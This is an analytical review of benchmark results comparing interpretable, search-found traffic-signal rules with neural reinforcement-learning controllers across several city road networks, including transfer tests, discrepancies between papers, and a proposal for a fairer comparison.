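| Network | Intersections | π-Light | Best neural controller | Max-pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Hangzhou site | 1 | 91 | 103 (TinyLight) | 121 |
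| Second Hangzhou site | 1 | 119 | 121 (TinyLight) | 139 |
| Los Angeles | 4 | 437 | 490 (TinyLight) | 588 |
| Atlanta | 5 | 231 | 248 (MPLight) | 261 |
| Jinan | 12 | 275 | 295 (MPLight) | 340 |
| Manhattan | 48 | 204 | 196 (MPLight) | 316 |

π-Light was the fastest on five networks, by 2% to 12%, and about 4% slower than MPLight in Manhattan. It was also more consistent. In Manhattan, its travel times had a standard deviation of half a second, compared with 168 seconds for TinyLight and 362 for FRAP. An agency that trained either of those networks once could easily get a bad copy.

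Later searches make it unlikely that large street networks need a neural controller, despite the Manhattan result. In Liao and colleagues' tests, SymLight had the shortest average travel time on all six networks, and its lead over MPLight in Manhattan was statistically significant. SymLight was also significantly faster than π-Light everywhere except the second Hangzhou site, where the two were about equal. The largest gap was in Los Angeles, where SymLight averaged 410 seconds and π-Light averaged 446. GPLight+ could run on only four of the networks because it can't handle intersections with different sets of phases, and SymLight was significantly faster on three of those four.

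Liao and colleagues also tested two other search methods with SymLight's formula language, and these reached 193 and 195 seconds in Manhattan. π-Light therefore probably did worse there because of its own language or search method, not because its controllers had to be readable.

### Where a neural controller wins

In the GPLight+ experiments, Liao and colleagues ran each learning method 30 times on six sets of traffic. GPLight+ had shorter average travel times than every neural controller on four of them. PressLight, a neural controller, clearly beat it on the other two, which were the busiest of three Jinan recordings (316 seconds to 329) and the busier of two from Hangzhou (397 to 410). On that Hangzhou traffic, about 310 more vehicles completed their trips within the hour under PressLight.

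PressLight trains a separate network for each intersection, while GPLight+ uses one formula everywhere. MPLight, which also shares its parameters across intersections, was slower than GPLight+ on all six. PressLight's advantage may therefore come from adapting to each intersection. Separate formulas could also do this, but engineers would then have 12 to read in Jinan instead of one.

### EvoSignal against 12 other controllers

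*EvoSignal* tests its default program against a stronger set of 12 rivals, including Advanced-CoLight and the language models LightGPT and Traffic-R1. The tests use three traffic recordings from 12 intersections in Jinan and two from 16 in Hangzhou. On all five recordings, the program's average waiting time was lower than the best rival's, by 16.8% to 49.2%.

Its travel times were less impressive. On the busiest Jinan recording, it took 278 seconds, slower than four rivals, the fastest being LightGPT at 274. The waiting measure restarts whenever a vehicle moves, so it favors the default program, which tends to change the light.

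A second EvoSignal program, from a search that gave more weight to travel time and queues, had a travel time of 272 seconds on the same Jinan traffic and beat all 12 rivals on all three measures. On the lighter Hangzhou recording, its travel time was 308 seconds, compared with 304 for Advanced-CoLight and 315 for the default program. A third program, evolved on the Hangzhou recording, came close to Advanced-CoLight with a travel time of 307 seconds, and its waiting time was about 15% below the best rival's.

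The second program's 308 seconds also depends on selection, because the researchers ran its search twice and presented the program that scored better in Jinan. The appendix gives a mean of 311 seconds for the two on the Hangzhou traffic, so the other must have taken about 314, which is slower than four of the rivals. Differences of a few seconds in these tables aren't enough to establish which kind of controller is better.

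### Moving a controller to another city

Agencies can't always train a controller on local traffic. Gu and colleagues note that collecting data for every intersection in a city is laborious, and that new roads have no data yet. So they trained controllers in one place and ran them unchanged in another.

After training at the second Hangzhou site, MPLight took 1,241 seconds in Jinan, FRAP took 864, and π-Light took 278, three seconds more than when it trained in Jinan. Max-pressure took 340 seconds in Jinan. In Manhattan, the π-Light program trained at the same Hangzhou site took 209 seconds, and MPLight took 1,782.

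Training at a single intersection is a hard test for a network because the training includes no traffic released by a neighbouring signal. But MPLight also did badly when it was trained on Manhattan's 48 intersections and tested at the second Hangzhou site. It averaged 454 seconds there, with a standard deviation of 522, compared with 121 seconds for π-Light. The wide spread suggests that some copies of MPLight worked and others let traffic lock up.

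*CoLLMLight* provides evidence from researchers who weren't promoting a readable rule. They trained several neural controllers on an artificial network of 16 intersections and ran them on the busiest Jinan recording. Lai and colleagues had tested the same controllers on that recording, with the same signal timings and main training settings, but had trained them on real traffic.

| Controller | Trained on real traffic | Trained on the artificial network |
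|---|---|---|
| CoLight | 280 s | 517 s |
| Advanced-CoLight | 275 s | 414 s |
| MPLight | 308 s | 462 s |
| PressLight | 292 s | 377 s |
| Max-pressure (no training) | 282 s | 283 s |

After the move to Jinan, vehicles took longer under CoLight than under a fixed timetable, where they took 482 seconds. The results in New York were more mixed. On one recording from 196 intersections, vehicles took 1,038 seconds under Advanced-CoLight and 1,223 under max-pressure. Training on the artificial network may have prepared controllers better for New York, because roads are 300 metres long in both, compared with 400 and 800 metres in Jinan. But CoLight, MPLight and PressLight all did worse than max-pressure in New York too.

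These results support the claim that large networks transfer badly, but size can't be the whole explanation. EcoLight's 162-parameter network transferred between the two Hangzhou sites with no loss, taking 135 seconds at the second site whether or not it had trained there. TinyLight, which is also very small, went from 121 seconds to 703. It selects its two measurements during training, and those that suited the first site may not have suited the second.

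Rules found by search have also transferred well between whole road networks. EvoSignal's 308-second result in Hangzhou came from a program evolved in Jinan. Its third program, evolved in Hangzhou, achieved 275 seconds on the busiest Jinan recording, about the same as Advanced-CoLight.

### Why CoLight takes 857 seconds in one table and 280 in another

In the π-Light and SymLight papers, CoLight takes 857 seconds in Jinan, with a standard deviation of 451. In *EvoSignal*, it takes 280 seconds and beats max-pressure. CoLight therefore appears useless in Jinan in the first two papers but competitive in the third.

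The traffic is probably the same. Under π-Light, 97 vehicles a minute completed their trips, or about 5,820 in the hour. The two lighter Jinan recordings contain only 4,365 and 5,494 vehicles, too few to produce that total. The busiest contains 6,295. If these set out evenly over the hour and each trip takes 275 seconds, about 480 are still on the road at the end and 5,815 have finished, or about 97 a minute.

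The rules for operating the signals do differ. The GPLight+ experiments used a third set of rules on the busiest Jinan recording.

| | π-Light and SymLight tests | GPLight+ tests | EvoSignal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest time between decisions | 20 s | 10 s | 30 s |
| Time lost when the light changes | 3 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Phases to choose from | 8 or 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Fixed-time control | 457 s | 542 s | 482 s |
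| Max-pressure | 340 s | 375 s | 282 s |
| MPLight | 295 s | 341 s | 308 s |
| CoLight | 857 s | not tested | 280 s |
| Fastest EvoSignal, GPLight+ or π-Light rule | 275 s | 329 s | 272 s |

The 20-second figure comes from Liao and colleagues. Their run of π-Light in Jinan came within half a second of the result Gu and colleagues reported, so the two groups probably used the same settings.

Max-pressure has nothing to train, so differences in training can't explain why its travel time ranges from 282 to 375 seconds. It did worse the more often it could change the light, which makes sense because its formula leaves out the time lost in each change. But the number of phases also differs, and each team may have programmed the rule differently. Liao and colleagues varied only the phase length and report that SymLight did well at 10, 15 and 20 seconds. The number of phases and the time lost in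 each change would need the same kind of test.

CoLight's results differ by 577 seconds between the first and third columns, compared with 59 seconds for max-pressure. The settings that slowed max-pressure could also have made CoLight harder to train, since it had at least twice as many phases to choose from. Xing and colleagues, who first published the 857-second figure, describe a pressure reward, whereas CoLight's developers used queue length, so the two versions may also have been trained with different rewards. The standard deviation suggests that training failed in some runs but not others. For example, five runs of about 430 seconds and five of about 1,285 would give the same mean and standard deviation.

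Results for New York conflict in a similar way. On 48 intersections, Chauhan and colleagues, who developed EcoLight, reported 311 seconds for CoLight, 323 for EcoLight's own network and 769 for max-pressure. Gu and colleagues' table, which covers 48 Manhattan intersections, lists 1,713 seconds for CoLight, 1,015 for EcoLight's network and 316 for max-pressure. The traffic may not be identical, but that alone would be unlikely to reverse the order so completely.

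CoLight's 857 seconds is good evidence that it can be hard to train, which matters to an agency, but poor evidence that a readable rule outperforms a well-trained network. π-Light is three times as fast as CoLight in that result, but only 7% faster than MPLight in the same table. In the third column's tests, where CoLight trained properly, EvoSignal's second program was 1% faster than Advanced-CoLight. The advantage of readable rules shrinks against better neural controllers, and one neural controller, PressLight, beat the readable GPLight+ on the Jinan traffic.

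### Reused scores and unequal chances

Researchers often copy the scores of competing methods from earlier papers. CoLight's result in Jinan is the same to a hundredth of a second in all three papers that report it. SymLight's table lists 328 seconds for FRAP in Jinan, the figure from Xing and colleagues, although Gu and colleagues had since obtained 310. *EvoSignal* uses scores from Lai and colleagues for 11 of the 12 methods it compares against, and averages of three evaluations for the other, Traffic-R1.

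Copying results from earlier papers saves computing time and stops researchers from weakening a competing method by training it carelessly, but it also preserves mistakes. Lai and colleagues give 281.58 seconds for max-pressure on the busiest Jinan recording. *CoLLMLight* and *From Single Agent to Multi-Agent* (2024) both give about 282.58, with nearly identical waiting times. The 281.58 figure is probably a typing error, and EvoSignal's table repeats it. A one-second error is harmless here, but results from a failed training run would do harm if they spread the same way.

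The searches also had advantages unrelated to readability. π-Light used about 450 simulated runs to search for the shortest average travel time, the measure used to rank the controllers in the final table. The neural controllers trained for 128 runs on substitutes such as pressure. Gu and colleagues say that the networks had stopped improving by then, and that π-Light still took less computing time in Jinan, 0.47 hours compared with 0.92 for MPLight. But they don't report whether a network would have done better if they had saved many versions during training and kept the one with the shortest travel time.

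Inputs can matter more than the form of the rule. On the lighter Hangzhou recording, a richer description of the traffic cut the time from 323 seconds with CoLight to 304 with Advanced-CoLight. EvoSignal's second program, which also receives pressure and approaching vehicles, was within 4 seconds of Advanced-CoLight. When a readable rule beats a network that receives different measurements, the measurements may explain the difference.

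### Short simulations and heavy traffic

All of these comparisons used CityFlow, and most used the same few public recordings. Jinan appears in every one, so researchers may have gradually adapted their designs to its 12 intersections. The simulations are also short: Liao and colleagues report 15 minutes for Atlanta, 30 for Los Angeles and an hour for the rest. A controller that slowly builds up a queue on a side street may still perform well in a 15-minute simulation.

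The main π-Light results also come from controllers tested in the same settings where they were trained. The searched rules passed the transfer tests, which are a useful check on this. But none of these papers tests the rules with broken detectors or blocked lanes, which caused serious problems for some neural controllers.

*EvoSignal* concludes that the advantages of its method don't extend uniformly to heavier traffic. Its appendix describes a test with 24,000 vehicles an hour in Jinan, almost four times as many as in the busiest recording. Three programs from the default search averaged 855 seconds of travel time and 197 seconds of waiting time. Three from ShinkaEvolve, another search method that uses a language model, averaged 823 and 116 seconds.

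That test included none of the 12 rivals, so it doesn't show whether a neural controller would have done better. Lai and colleagues had trained neural controllers on ordinary traffic and tested them on the same heavy traffic, where they performed worse than max-pressure. Heavy traffic may therefore be difficult for both kinds of controller, but a direct comparison is missing, though it would be easy to run.

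### A comparison that could settle the question

A fair test would give readable and neural controllers the same inputs, phases, decision intervals and amount of simulated traffic. Each method's developers would train their own controller, so that no comparison relied on, for example, a version of CoLight trained by a competitor. They would train it on some days and test it on others, including days with very heavy traffic, failed detectors and blocked lanes.

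The test should also include a small neural network chosen by average travel time, like the formulas. If the network matched the formulas, their advantage over MPLight would come from the search's objective. If it did worse with the same inputs, that would support the claim that simple formulas are easier to find. Testing a shared rule against separate rules for each intersection would show whether PressLight's wins came from adapting to local conditions.

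Ten runs may be too few to show that two controllers perform equally well. If travel times vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, about the same as MPLight's in Jinan, two controllers with equal averages over ten runs each could still have a true difference of about 3.5 seconds. With thirty runs each, the difference could be 2 seconds. An agency should decide beforehand how large a difference it would accept in exchange for a rule its engineers can read, because "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a loss that matters to drivers.
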